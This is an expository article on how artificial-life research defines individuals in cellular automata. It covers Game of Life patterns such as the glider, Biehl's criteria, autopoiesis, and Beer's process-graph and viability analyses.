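# Finding Individuals and Agents in Cellular Automata and Artificial-Life Simulations

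## Patterns in a cellular automaton and the problem of finding individuals

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at the same time, each by the same rule applied to its neighbourhood. In some cellular automata, shapes appear that hold together, travel and repair small damage, and people who watch them soon describe them as individual things that survive or collide. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike behaviour in simulations and other constructed systems, have long asked whether a definition can justify this description. The answer matters for a formal account of agents, because an agent has to be distinct from its surroundings before it can act on them.

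The subject goes back to the mid-1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann set out to prove that a machine could build a copy of itself. At the suggestion of his friend Stanislaw Ulam, he used a grid whose cells each had 29 possible states, and proved that a configuration of about 200,000 cells would reproduce itself. The Game of Life, which the Cambridge mathematician John Horton Conway devised in the late 1960s, has only two states per cell. Gardner's *The Game of Life, Part I*, a reprint of the 1970 magazine column that introduced the game to the public, gives the rule in a few lines.

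### The Game of Life and its basic patterns

Every cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, the cells that touch it along an edge or at a corner. A live cell stays live if it has two or three live neighbours and dies otherwise. A dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three live neighbours. All cells update at once, and each update is called a tick.

The block is a two-by-two square of live cells. Each cell touches the other three, so all four survive, and no dead cell around the square touches more than two of them, so no new cells come alive. According to the LifeWiki entry *Block*, it is the most common object to emerge from random starting grids. The blinker is a row of three live cells. Its end cells have one live neighbour each and die, the middle cell has two and survives, and the dead cells directly above and below the middle have three and come alive. The horizontal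 row becomes vertical, and a tick later it turns back.

The glider has five live cells in a three-by-three square, and it moves. Here it is at ticks 0 to 4, in a window that stays put (O for live, a dot for dead):

```
tick 0    tick 1    tick 2    tick 3    tick 4

.O..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..O.      O.O.      ..O.      .O..      ..O.
OOO.      .OO.      O.O.      ..OO      ...O
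....      .O..      .OO.      .OO.      .OOO
```

At the first tick, the top cell and the bottom-left cell die because each has only one live neighbour. The dead cell at the left of the middle row and the dead cell under the middle of the bottom row come alive because each has three. At every later tick, two cells again die, two come alive and three survive. After two ticks, the shape is the original flipped about a diagonal and moved down one row. After four ticks, it is the original shape again, one cell down and one cell to the right.

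Richard Guy, a mathematician working with Conway's group, found the glider in 1969, according to LifeWiki's *Glider*, though accounts of the game often credit Conway. Guy was tracking debris from a larger pattern when he called the others over, saying "there's a piece that's walking!" He recognized a moving object by sight, without a definition to apply.

Bert Chan's Lenia is a continuous cellular automaton related to the Game of Life. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1, which changes in small steps according to a weighted average over a wide neighbourhood. Many Lenia patterns are soft-edged blobs that glide, spin and recover their shape after a disturbance.

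### Why a glider needs a criterion

Nothing in the rule of the Game of Life corresponds to a glider. A program that runs the game stores cell states and counts neighbours, and it would compute the same future grid if nobody had ever noticed that some groups of cells travel. Anyone who claims that a glider is a thing, and that some other collection of cells is not, therefore needs a criterion that the rule does not supply. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, treats this as a small version of an older puzzle. The laws of physics are the same in a region that contains a person and in one that does not, yet the two regions differ, and one would like to state the difference without adding to the laws.

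The search for individuals starts from the set of all patterns. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) defines a pattern as particular values on a particular set of cells, at one time or over several, with every other cell left unspecified. The same cell at two different ticks counts as two variables, so a window of nine cells over five ticks has 45 variables. Each can be live, dead or unspecified in a pattern, so this window alone allows 3⁴⁵ patterns, about 3 × 10²¹.

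Almost all patterns in a cellular automaton are poor candidates for individuals. Biehl's examples are half a glider together with half a block far away, and a glider at one tick together with a distant block at the next. It would be consistent to call every pattern an individual, a position philosophers call unrestricted composition, but then the word would not distinguish any pattern from any other. Biehl calls the task of choosing a smaller set of patterns the problem of identity.

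Time makes that choice harder. Two gliders can collide and leave only one; the glossary *Life Lexicon* lists one such collision at right angles and one head-on. Did one glider absorb the other and survive, or were both destroyed and a new one formed? Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2017) raise this question in *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, using a similar collision in a one-dimensional automaton. They argue that a method that identifies shapes one tick at a time can find all three gliders without answering the question, because it doesn't link shapes at different times. Their own method evaluates whole stretches of space and time at once. They showed that it could in principle settle the glider case, but not that it does.

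### Biehl's three demands

Biehl uses agents to narrow down the possible definitions of an individual. Every agent is an individual, so a definition that rules out a feature of known agents wrongly excludes those agents and should be rejected. The definition must allow each such feature but should not require it, since a block never moves and may still be an individual. Biehl offers this reasoning as a heuristic, not a proof, and discusses three such features that the glider already has.

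An individual may extend over space and time. A glider, for example, consists of several cells, and people call it the same glider from one tick to the next. Biehl calls this compositionality, and hardly anyone would dispute it.

An individual may also pass from one set of cells to another, which Biehl calls degree-of-freedom traversal. *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, an earlier paper by Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, split this into two features of living things, metabolism and motility. Metabolism causes difficulty in a model made of particles, because a bacterium replaces its molecules, and tracking the original ones eventually means following particles that drift about in its environment. Motility causes difficulty in a model made of places, such as a cellular automaton, because the bacterium swims out of the places it occupied.

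Finally, an individual may develop differently in different surroundings, or appear in one run but not in another. Biehl calls this counterfactual variation. The individual can vary in extent, covering different cells in the two runs, or in value, covering the same cells in different states.

The glider shows what these demands exclude. Suppose someone declares the nine cells of the three-by-three square at tick 0 to be the individual. At tick 8 all nine are dead, and they stay dead while the glider travels on. The natural repair is to let the set change with time, nine cells at tick 0, a slightly different nine at tick 1, and so on, so that the sets form a slanting tube through the run with the glider always inside. Biehl grants that this repair meets the demand about passing from cell to cell. Variation between runs is what defeats it. Take the same square, and exchange the states of the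 centre cell and the cell just below it:

```
.O.      .O.
..O      .OO
OOO      O.O
```

Biehl uses a pair like this as an example of variation in value. Both squares are gliders, but the left one moves down and to the right, and the right one moves up and to the right. By tick 8, the tube that fitted the first run contains only dead cells in the second. A set of cells is the same in every run, and only its values change. An individual whose location can differ between runs must therefore be a pattern, meaning a set of cells together with their values. Biehl and colleagues raise this objection against any method that averages over all runs before it separates an individual from its surroundings.

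However, a set of cells is enough to identify an individual if every possible assignment of values to those cells counts as a state of that individual. Standard models of an agent and its environment make this assumption about the agent's memory, which is reasonable for a robot with a fixed memory chip but much less so for a glider.

How far the argument extends beyond simulations is less certain. In a cellular automaton, anyone can run both starting states and compare the results. Nobody can rerun the history of the biosphere, so Biehl instead relies on the symmetry of physical laws, by which either of two fish in identical aquariums could have been where the other is. The requirement about moving from cell to cell also has a loophole, since relabelling the cells at each time step can make a moving pattern stationary in the description. Biehl accepts this but notes that no relabelling can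 make every individual stationary at once if a stationary individual and a moving one share a cell at some moment. Birth, death, growth and replication would presumably add further requirements, which the thesis leaves for later work.

### Information, intervention and light cones

Many of the proposed criteria use information theory, which measures how uncertain variables depend on one another. A single run of the Game of Life has no uncertainty because the starting state determines everything after it. An ensemble, which is a probability distribution over runs or states, supplies the probabilities. Biehl and colleagues construct one by choosing a distribution over starting states and applying the rule to it at each step. The probability of a pattern is then the total probability of the starting states whose runs contain it. If nine coin flips fill a three-by-three square on an otherwise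 blank grid, 16 of the 512 equally likely fillings are gliders, so a run starts with a glider with probability 1/32.

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a variable in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A cell that is equally likely to be live or dead has an entropy of 1 bit. *Life Lexicon* gives a density of about 0.0287 live cells for random starting grids after their activity has died down, so a cell picked at random from one of these grids has an entropy of about 0.19 bits. Finding the cell live carries a surprise of −log₂ 0.0287, or 5.1 bits, and finding it dead carries a surprise of 0.04 bits.

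Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. If a block occupies a certain spot in half of an ensemble's runs and the spot is blank in the other half, any two of the block's four cells share 1 bit, while two cells set by independent coin flips share 0 bits.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the mutual information between X and Y when a third variable Z is already known. For two cells of that block, it drops from 1 bit to 0 once a third cell of the block is known, because the third cell already determines the other two. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. Under the parity rule, a cell is live at the next tick exactly when an odd number of its four edge neighbours are live now. If the neighbours are independent coin flips, the upper and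 right neighbours share no information, but they share a full bit given the other two neighbours and the cell's next state.

These quantities are averages over the ensemble, so they describe sets of cells, and Biehl concludes that they cannot measure a pattern's identity as they stand. The remedy is to skip the averaging and compute log₂ [p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))] for the particular values a and b that occur. For two live cells of the block, this gives log₂ (0.5 / 0.25), again 1 bit. The result depends on the ensemble as well as the rule. With only one possible starting state, every value is zero, even if the grid contains a glider.

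An intervention sets some cells by hand and then lets the system run, and the result can differ sharply from what observation suggests. In the ensemble with the block, an observer who sees one of the four cells dead can conclude that the other three are dead too. But if an experimenter kills one cell of an existing block, the other three stay live. The killed cell then has three live neighbours, so it comes back to life on the next tick and the block is whole again.

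The light cone of a cell consists of all earlier cells that can influence it, or all later cells that it can influence. The state of a cell depends on a three-by-three square one tick earlier, a five-by-five square two ticks earlier, and in general on (2k + 1)² cells k ticks earlier, so 81 cells for k = 4. Influence spreads by at most one cell per tick in any direction, including diagonally. Conway called this limit the speed of light. The glider moves one cell diagonally every four ticks, which is a quarter of the speed of light.

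### The test cases

Seven cases that anyone can check by hand bring out most of the differences between the criteria.

- On the blank grid every cell is dead and stays dead. A criterion that rests on persistence alone would count any empty region as an individual.
- The block persists in the same cells and the same states.
- The blinker stays in place but changes state. Its middle cell is always live, and the four cells around the middle are live two at a time, so it is unclear whether one phase is the individual or the whole cycle.
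- The glider changes both its shape and its cells.
- Two blocks with one empty column between them fill a five-by-two rectangle. LifeWiki's *Bi-block* classes the pair as a "pseudo still life", and whether it is one individual or two depends on what a criterion does with the dead cells in the gap, which touch both blocks.
- Two identical gliders fly in the same direction, far apart. They are equal in shape, and if the ensemble always contains both or neither, each carries full information about the other. Yet a change to one cannot reach the other, a thousand columns away, in fewer than a thousand ticks.
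- The parity rule, which Gardner credits to Edward Fredkin of MIT at around 1960, replaces the rule of the Game of Life altogether. It copies every starting pattern, a random smudge as faithfully as a glider shape, so copying on its own cannot mark out an individual there.

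## Autopoiesis and networks of self-producing processes

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis" in the early 1970s from the Greek for "self" and "produce". To say what life is, they looked at how the parts of a living thing produce one another. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer notes in *A Factory that Makes Itself* that most other attempts list either life's material ingredients or its typical characteristics, such as metabolism, growth and self-replication. According to Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, the theory of autopoiesis leaves reproduction and evolution out of its account of living things because something must exist before it can be copied, so copying can't define an individual.

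Maturana and Varela define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, where the components continually regenerate the network through their interactions and make the system a concrete unit in the space where they exist. The standard example is a living cell. Its reactions make enzymes, without which most of those reactions would run too slowly, and the lipids of a membrane that keeps the mixture from diffusing away.

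The definition relies on a distinction between structure and organisation. A system's structure is all its components with their properties and relations, and it changes from moment to moment. Its organisation is the subset of those relations that makes it the kind of thing it is. A bacterium's structure changes as it replaces its molecules, but the bacterium dies only when its organisation breaks down. Gaul adds that one structure realises many organisations at once, just as one animal is this particular dog, a dog and a mammal.

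### The 1974 automaton and its checklist

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, illustrated the definition with a computer simulation of a minimal case. Three kinds of element (substrate, catalyst and links) move at random on a two-dimensional grid. A catalyst turns two neighbouring substrate elements into one link. Links bond end to end into chains, and occasionally a link falls apart into two substrate elements. Substrate can pass through a chain, but catalysts and other links cannot.

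Suppose a chain closes into a ring around a catalyst. Substrate keeps entering, and the catalyst keeps turning it into links that can't leave. When a link in the ring falls apart, a loose link inside can drift into the gap and bond with the two ends. The ring keeps the catalyst and loose links together, which allows them to keep repairing it.

The rules published in 1974 for the best-known demonstration of autopoiesis were incomplete. McMullin and Varela (1997), in *Rediscovering Computational Autopoiesis*, rebuilt the model and found that it needed an unmentioned rule, chain-based bond inhibition, which stops a loose link from bonding while it is close to an existing chain. Without this rule, the loose links inside the ring bond with one another, and too few stay free to fill a gap. McMullin (1997), in *Computational Autopoiesis*, had recovered the rule by comparing the published experiments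 with the original FORTRAN code, which the report reprints.

The 1974 paper also contains a six-step test for recognising an autopoietic system, which Whitaker (2001), in *Autopoiesis Checklist*, sets out with the original wording. A candidate must pass every step:

1. It has identifiable boundaries.
2. It has components.
3. Relations among the properties of the components determine how they interact and change.
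4. The components of the boundary form it through their own interactions and their preferences for certain neighbours.
5. Interactions among the components produce those boundary components, either from earlier components or from outside material that enters through the boundary.
6. Interactions among the components produce all the other components too, except permanent ones that take part in producing the rest.

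The exception in step 6 covers the catalyst, which nothing in the model produces. Step 4 rules out the three-by-three square that an observer draws around a glider, because the observer decides where the square's edges are. Whitaker warns that the list is concise but unclear, because each step assumes the reader knows Maturana and Varela's vocabulary.

The ring of links passes the test, but its designers wrote a catalyst and a membrane material into the rules, so an observer knows in advance what to look for. The checklist is much harder to apply to the Game of Life, which has only live and dead cells.

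### McMullin's questions about the block, the blinker and the glider

In March 1993, Barry McMullin, an engineer at Dublin City University, asked readers of The Observer (1993), an email forum on autopoiesis that Whitaker edited, to state the structure, organisation and boundary of the block, the blinker and the glider. He also asked whether each is organisationally closed (whether its processes form a self-sustaining loop), whether each is autopoietic, and whether such questions have definite answers.

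The replies appeared in The Observer later that month. Conor Doherty judged the block to be closed but not autopoietic, because it has no equivalent of metabolism and is "more like a rock". He accepted the blinker and the glider as autopoietic "informatically", and identified the boundary as the cells next to the pattern. Whitaker thought that none of the three was autopoietic, because the computer running the game produces their components, not the patterns themselves. He admitted that he would probably have given slightly different answers on another day. Hans-Erik Nissen questioned the choice of example and quoted Varela's 1979 book, according to which models like Conway's are used to study reproduction and evolution and take the identity of the reproducing thing for granted.

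Responding in The Observer in April, McMullin granted that Conway had not been studying self-maintenance but denied that this settled anything. If a ring of links can be autopoietic and a glider cannot, he argued, some concrete difference between the two models must explain why, and the designers' motives are not such a difference. To remove the computer from the discussion, he imagined the game built from a million matchbox-sized boxes, each with a light, a switch and wires to its eight neighbours. A glider on this machine, which he named Twinkle, is a pattern of physical states. Whitaker's objection still partly applies, since the boxes do the updating, but molecules likewise obey the laws of physics whether or not they belong to a bacterium.

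### Beer's process graphs

Beer began to work out a systematic answer in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004), which examines a glider in autopoietic terms. He treats it as a toy model, which he describes in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020) as useful for honing intuitions and building mathematical tools. He takes the Game of Life's rule as a physics and derives a simple chemistry from it.

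The components are the cells, live and dead. A process is one application of the rule, in which the nine cells of a three-by-three square are the reactants and the next state of the centre cell is the product. The square has 512 possible configurations, so there are 512 processes, in four classes. In 56 of them a dead cell comes alive (production), and in 172 a live cell dies (destruction). The other two classes are maintenance processes, of which 84 keep a live cell live and 200 keep a dead cell dead.

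Beer defines a pattern's boundary as every dead cell that touches one of its live cells. Since a cell responds only to its eight neighbours, nothing outside this ring can affect a live cell without first changing a cell in the ring. This follows from how the grid's cells are connected, and does not establish whether the ring also separates inside from outside statistically. One process is linked to another whenever the product of the first is a reactant of the second at the next tick. The pattern's organisation is the resulting graph of processes and links.

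Some neighbours of the ring cells lie outside the individual and could be in any state. Beer therefore describes the ring cells with partial processes, which leave those neighbours, and hence the product, unspecified. A partial process on a dead cell becomes either production or maintenance, depending on the states of the outside neighbours.

The block's four live cells and twelve ring cells fill a four-by-four square, and each of these 16 cells is the centre of a process. The live cells have all their neighbours inside the square, so they run maintenance processes whatever surrounds it. The ring cells run partial processes. A corner ring cell touches one live cell and five unknown cells, and it comes alive if exactly two of the five are live. A side ring cell touches two live cells and three unknown cells, and it comes alive if exactly one of the three is live.

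The product of each process feeds the process centred on the same cell and the processes centred on the neighbouring cells within the square. This gives the following number of outgoing links for each cell:

```
4  6  6  4
6  9  9  6
6  9  9  6
4  6  6  4
```

The graph weakens Doherty's comparison with a rock, because each live cell in a block survives only while at least two of the other three are live. On a blank grid, killing any two cells therefore kills the remaining two at the next tick.

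The blinker is a less clear case. On a blank grid, a horizontal blinker and its ring fill three rows and five columns, and a vertical one fills five rows and three columns, so the two rectangles share only nine cells. At every tick, six ring cells leave the individual, and six dead cells that its own processes did not produce join it. Gaul's graph of the blinker circles the processes whose centre cell has no source within the network. Step 5 of the checklist allows a system to build its boundary from outside material, so a generous reader can still say the blinker passes, but those six cells come from outside ready-made.

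A glider and its ring cover 22 cells, five live and 17 dead. In both forms of the glider, three live cells survive, two die, and one dead cell is sure to stay dead. The other 16 processes are partial, including both births that carry the glider forward. One live cell in the wrong place just outside the ring can prevent a birth. Each form comes in four orientations and two mirror images, which makes 16 shapes and 16 × 22 = 352 processes in total.

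*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) presents the full graph of the glider, which has 352 processes and 5,912 links. An earlier graph by Beer described only a glider on a blank grid. The full graph follows the partial processes through the different surroundings in which a glider remains a glider. Thirty-two of the processes feed nothing else in the network. Beer and colleagues regard these as waste that the glider sheds as it moves, and they don't count them as part of the closed network.

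Beer and colleagues then showed that the glider's shape can be rebuilt from the graph alone. Their program takes each process and sorts the processes that it feeds into groups that agree both on the product and on where they must lie relative to one another. Each group is a small fragment of a layout. The program merges two fragments when they contain the same processes and their geometry fits, and it repeats this, like somebody assembling a jigsaw puzzle, until nothing more will merge. It ends with 16 layouts, one for each shape of the glider. (Anyone who deletes the waste processes beforehand has to restore them in an extra step.)

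The result is less surprising than it sounds, since every process already specifies how its nine cells are arranged. But it does show that the graph of the organisation, which records which process feeds which, is enough to determine every shape that the structure can take. The graph can also be used to derive the disturbances that a glider can survive, which Beer had earlier enumerated in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*.

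### Larger neighbourhoods and continuous space

Gaul's *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean Automata* (2024) extended the method to Larger than Life, a family of cellular automata in which the neighbourhood reaches ρ cells in every direction. Birth and survival depend on the density of live cells in the neighbourhood, and the Game of Life is the member with ρ = 1. Gaul's main example, Bosco's rule, has ρ = 5, so each neighbourhood has 121 cells, including the centre. A dead cell comes alive if 34 to 45 of these are live, and a live cell survives if 33 to 57 are.

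The block under Bosco's rule is a six-by-six square. Each of its cells has all 36 live cells within reach and survives, while a dead cell beside the square has at most 30 within reach and stays dead. The ring is now five cells wide, so the block and its ring contain 256 cells and 256 processes. Counting as before gives 21,316 links. Links connect 39% of all ordered pairs of processes when ρ = 1 and 33% when ρ = 5, and the share approaches 25/81, or about 31%, as the neighbourhood grows.

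Gaul's thesis makes this convergence precise. The graphs tend towards a graphon, which replaces the list of nodes and links with a function on a continuous space of processes. The limit belongs to RealLife, an automaton that Pivato defined in 2007, in which space is continuous but time passes in steps. Because a single point has no area and cannot change any density, Gaul treats shapes that differ only at isolated points as the same.

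The thesis also reverses the derivation to find which rules could support a given organisation. This is easy to do by hand for a two-by-two block on an otherwise blank grid. The rule must let a live cell with three live neighbours survive, and it must not bring a dead cell with zero, one or two live neighbours to life. The rest of the rule can vary, so blocks persist in many automata besides Conway's.

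Process graphs cannot yet be used to analyze Lenia. Beer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear what should replace the graph when the processes form a continuum. Gaul's graphons offer a replacement for the continuous space of RealLife, but cells there are still either live or dead, while Lenia's cells can take intermediate values.

### Trivial closure and precariousness

Closure alone is too easy to achieve. On a blank grid, every cell runs a process that keeps it dead, and its product feeds the processes around it, so any region contains a network that sustains itself. Beer's procedure skips such regions because it starts from live cells, but the idea of closure doesn't exclude them. Gaul points out more generally that the original definition admits trivial networks, whose processes don't really depend on one another, and therefore reads it as also requiring precariousness, meaning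 that the system must fall apart without continual upkeep.

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, examine this demand, which is central to the enactive approach, a school of thought about cognition that grew out of autopoiesis. They distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility and illustrate all three with a glider. In their analysis, the three kinds differ in which aspects of a system its definition fixes and which emerge, and so can disintegrate.

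A system is systemically fragile if it can break up as a whole. A glider in the Game of Life can break up because it emerges from a grid that exists without it. Many models of living cells lack this property. They list the reactions as equations, so the network can't break up, and the modeller has to declare the cell dead when some concentration crosses a chosen limit. *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* recommends Game of Life patterns as toy models in which the limits of survival arise from the system itself.

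Applied to single processes, the requirement distinguishes the block from the blank grid. A block vanishes when it loses two cells. A dead cell on the blank grid stays dead even if one or two of its neighbours come alive, so it doesn't depend on any particular neighbour. Thermodynamics has no direct counterpart in a game without energy. But the game has something like decay, since an isolated live cell dies at the next tick, while an isolated dead cell stays dead forever.

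This last asymmetry is awkward for Beer's choice of boundary. The block depends on its ring, because if any ring cell came alive, at least one block cell would have four live neighbours and die. But the ring hardly depends on the block. If the four live cells are removed from an otherwise blank grid, the twelve dead cells around them stay dead. A living cell's membrane, by contrast, breaks down without the metabolism inside it, and so does the ring of links in the 1974 model. So Beer's boundary is necessary to the pattern but is not produced by it in the same sense.

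Maturana would have rejected all these examples. According to Gaul, the original definition did not strictly require physical space, but Maturana insisted in 2002 that autopoiesis can exist only among molecules. *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, an essay on artificial life, likewise concludes that the concept allows artificial life made by biochemistry but not life that exists only in a computer. On this reading, even the 1974 simulation is not autopoietic. The restriction matters a great deal for deciding what is alive, but much less for telling a glider from its surroundings, which requires only that the network of processes exist on the grid.

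### What closure settles and what the observer chooses

Closure excludes many bad candidates. Biehl's example of half a glider together with half a block has no closed network. For two gliders a thousand columns apart, the graph of processes has two unconnected pieces, because no process in one glider feeds a process in the other. It is therefore natural to count them as two individuals with the same organisation.

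The method finds no individuals under the parity rule. The topmost live row of any finite pattern reappears one row higher at the next tick, because a cell just above that row has one live neighbour if the cell below it is live and none otherwise. The same happens on the other three sides. Every finite pattern therefore keeps spreading, so none returns to its original shape and size, and no finite network can close. Varela wrote in 1979 that reproduction entails some form of self-maintenance or identity. If copying a shape counts as reproduction, the parity rule is a counterexample, because it copies shapes although no pattern maintains itself.

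The method is much less useful for finding a pattern in the first place. Gaul's 2024 paper says that a block "cannot be identified de novo", because an observer recognises it by its recurrence, and a block that is destroyed immediately never recurs. The observer can pick out every block, including those about to be destroyed, only after fixing a criterion for what counts as one.

The observer also has to decide which shapes count as the same individual. Suppose two stray live cells are added to the ring of the block under Bosco's rule. Each has at most 32 live cells within reach, counting itself, which is one too few to survive, while the block's own cells stay well within the survival range. One step later the strays are gone and the block is unchanged. Gaul suggests that the disturbed shape may count as a form of the block, but concedes that the time allowed for recovery is somewhat arbitrary.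 Gaul also estimates that the number of candidate forms grows exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood.

The ordinary block raises the same problem when an experimenter kills one of its cells and the other three restore it. The restoration is a production process in the block's interior, where its graph has only maintenance processes. Beer and colleagues count an individual as lost after any disruption to its organisation, so by their convention the old block died and a new one replaced it. If the convention allowed a disruption of one tick, the same block would have survived. They acknowledge that such a choice would change the derived limits of survival, which therefore depend partly on the observer.

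When two blocks are separated by one empty column, the resulting graph depends on where the observer starts. The blocks' rings overlap in the four cells of that column. An observer who starts from one block obtains the usual closed graph of 16 processes and treats the other block as part of the surroundings. An observer who starts from both obtains a single connected graph, also closed, with 28 processes and 190 links. The method provides no criterion for choosing between the two graphs.

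## How much disturbance a glider survives

A self-maintaining network survives some disturbances and breaks down under others. Maturana and Varela therefore also described an individual by listing the interactions it can undergo without losing its identity. For a small pattern in the Game of Life, this list is finite, and Beer has written it out for the glider.

Most models of living things also contain limits of survival, but the modeller sets them. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby described an organism by a few essential variables and a region they must stay within. Beer and colleagues call a limit set by the modeller an extrinsic viability constraint. An intrinsic constraint follows from the individual's own organisation, and only a systemically fragile individual, such as the glider, can have one. Beer and colleagues knew of very few models with intrinsic constraints, and of none in which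 anyone had worked those constraints out.

### Sixteen million surroundings

In 2014, Beer tested the glider against every possible arrangement of the cells around it. The glider and its ring occupy 22 cells, and 24 more surround them. Each of those 24 can be live or dead, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible surroundings. Rotating or mirroring a glider together with its surroundings only rotates or mirrors the result, so Beer needed to test just two of the 16 glider shapes. These were the wedge, the glider's form at ticks 0 and 2 of its cycle, and the rocket, its form at ticks 1 and 3. He placed each in every possible surrounding, left the rest of the grid empty, and checked whether a glider was there one tick later.

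The surroundings destroyed the wedge in 99.57% of cases and the rocket in 99.87%. The wedge survived 72,440 surroundings and the rocket survived 22,496.

The wedge at tick 0 shows why the share is so small. The dead cell under the middle of its bottom row has exactly three live neighbours and must come alive for the glider to continue as usual. Three of its other neighbours lie in the surroundings, one row further down, and a single live cell among them prevents the birth. The same check on every cell shows that seven of the 24 surrounding cells must be dead, six can be in any state, and the remaining 11 can take 130 of their 2,048 combinations. This gives 2⁶ × 130 = 8,320 surroundings in which the wedge carries on as if it were alone. A single live cell in the surroundings leaves the wedge unaffected in 13 of the 24 positions and destroys it in the other 11.

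The other surroundings that a glider survives change its course. Beer sorted them all into six classes by the shape that follows:

| Form now | Surroundings | Form at the next tick | Direction of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 8,320 | Rocket, as usual | Unchanged |
| Wedge | 21,112 | Wedge, one tick ahead in its cycle | Unchanged |
| Wedge | 34,816 | Rocket | Reversed |
| Wedge | 8,192 | Rocket, in the other phase | Reversed |
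| Rocket | 15,456 | Wedge, as usual | Unchanged |
| Rocket | 7,040 | Rocket | Turned by a right angle |

The wedge reverses direction in 59% of the surroundings it survives. Beer counts the result as the same glider, because his test requires only some glider shape in the right place.

The table can be drawn as what Beer calls an interaction graph, with the 16 shapes as nodes and each class of surroundings as an arrow from one shape to the next. The graph has 48 arrows, four from each wedge and two from each rocket. A sequence of at most four disturbances can turn any shape into any other. The 2024 paper obtained the same graph from the glider's process network, without testing any surroundings.

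Beer also calls this graph the glider's cognitive domain, Maturana and Varela's term for all the interactions a system can undergo without losing its identity. In their view, a system can know its surroundings only by changing in response to them and surviving the change. A wedge can respond in four ways, so it distinguishes only four kinds of surroundings, although an observer can tell 16.8 million apart. Beer admits that "cognitive" is controversial and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral.

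The number of nodes depends on which differences between gliders the observer counts. An observer who cares about absolute position needs 16 shapes for every cell of the grid. One who ignores orientation and handedness needs only two shapes, which reduces the six classes to four. Beer thinks the two shapes are arguably the right description of the glider's intrinsic state, but he uses all 16 because an observer needs them to describe where the glider is going.

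### The viability region

The 2014 test left everything beyond the 24 surrounding cells empty. Beer and colleagues added the next layer of 32 cells, for a total of 22 + 24 + 32 = 78 cells and 2⁷⁸ possible configurations. They define the glider's viability region as all configurations with a glider in the centre. A glider is still there after one tick in 183,360,743,800,832 of these, or about 0.13%, which form the region's interior. In the other 143,876,619,822,432,256, which form its boundary, the glider perishes.

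The 2014 figures for both forms together give 0.28%. The difference comes from the extra layer. When a glider moves, it takes over some cells from its surroundings, whose states depend partly on cells further out. Suppose a horizontal blinker lies three rows below the bottom row of the wedge at tick 0. All 24 cells next to the glider are dead, so this surrounding would count as harmless under the 2014 test. One tick later the blinker has turned vertical, and its top cell touches the glider's lowest live cell. All five live cells of the new rocket are in place, but the ring around them contains a live cell, so by Beer's definition the glider is gone.

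The boundary differs from the limits that modellers set by hand. A state on a hand-set limit may move out, move back inside or run along the edge, but a glider on the boundary by definition perishes at the next tick. Beer and colleagues also point out that the glider has no fixed list of essential variables. Which cells matter depends on the transition it is about to make, and some of them belong to the surroundings. The outer 32 cells help determine whether a configuration is in the interior, but they do not affect the glider until a tick later. A glider therefore cannot sense its limits and steer away from them.

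The 0.13% figure is a poor guide to how long gliders last in practice, because it gives every configuration equal weight. That is the same as setting the 56 surrounding cells by coin flips, and a grid that has been running for a while is much emptier. If each surrounding cell were independently live with probability 0.029, the density at which random grids settle, the wedge would carry on as usual about 72% of the time. The result depends on the ensemble, as it does for the information measures, and the 72% is only a rough comparison because live cells in a real grid sit in clumps.

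The share of surroundings a pattern survives also can't measure how much of an individual it is. The block is a simple comparison because it doesn't move and only the layer of 20 cells around its ring needs to be varied. Of the 1,048,576 possible surroundings, 15,125 (1.4%) leave its four live cells and 12 ring cells unchanged for one tick, which is more than ten times the glider's share. But 123,728 (11.8%) leave a blank four-by-four square blank, so this measure would rank empty space above both patterns. The share is informative only after another criterion, such as closure with precariousness, has ruled out the blank square.

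It also doesn't settle whether two blocks one column apart are two objects or one. Each block puts two live cells in the middle of one side of the other's surrounding layer, which is a harmless arrangement. Both blocks therefore survive, and this would be true whichever way we counted them.

### Glider and surroundings over many ticks

A glider that survives one tick may be destroyed on the next. In the interaction graph, the surroundings can take any form at each tick, regardless of their previous state. In an actual run, the surroundings follow the same rule as the glider, and the two disturb each other. Maturana and Varela call this history of mutual disturbance structural coupling.

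In 2014, Beer followed a glider in the simplest setting, fixing the 24 cells around it at the start and then leaving the grid alone. The wedge survives one tick in 72,440 surroundings and a second tick in 4,458 of them. It reaches the fifth tick in only 2,362 and gets past the tenth in 2,241, about 3% of the original 72,440. The interaction graph allows 208 five-tick histories from a given wedge, but only five occur in these runs. After the second tick, every surviving glider moves as if it were alone, so all the turning and reversing happens in the first two ticks.

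Larger surroundings allow longer histories. In a sample of runs with both layers filled, one glider went through five disturbances before it broke up, another flew off and left a block behind, and a third produced a second glider. Two gliders on an otherwise empty grid can't redirect each other, because every change of course needs live cells in at least two separate places around the glider, and one glider touches another on one side only. If both survive the encounter, both continue as usual. Enthusiasts have built devices in the Game of Life that appear to turn gliders. In every case that Beer examined, the device destroys the glider and produces a new one several ticks later, which his criterion counts as a death and a birth.

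On small enough grids, the analysis can be complete. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) also drew an interaction graph for the surroundings, which shows how they change when a glider disturbs them. A glider's life must be a possible path through both this graph and the glider's own, and this condition gives every life a glider can have on such a grid. Beer then located those lives in the graph of all possible states of the whole grid. The method is limited to small grids because the number of states doubles with every added cell.

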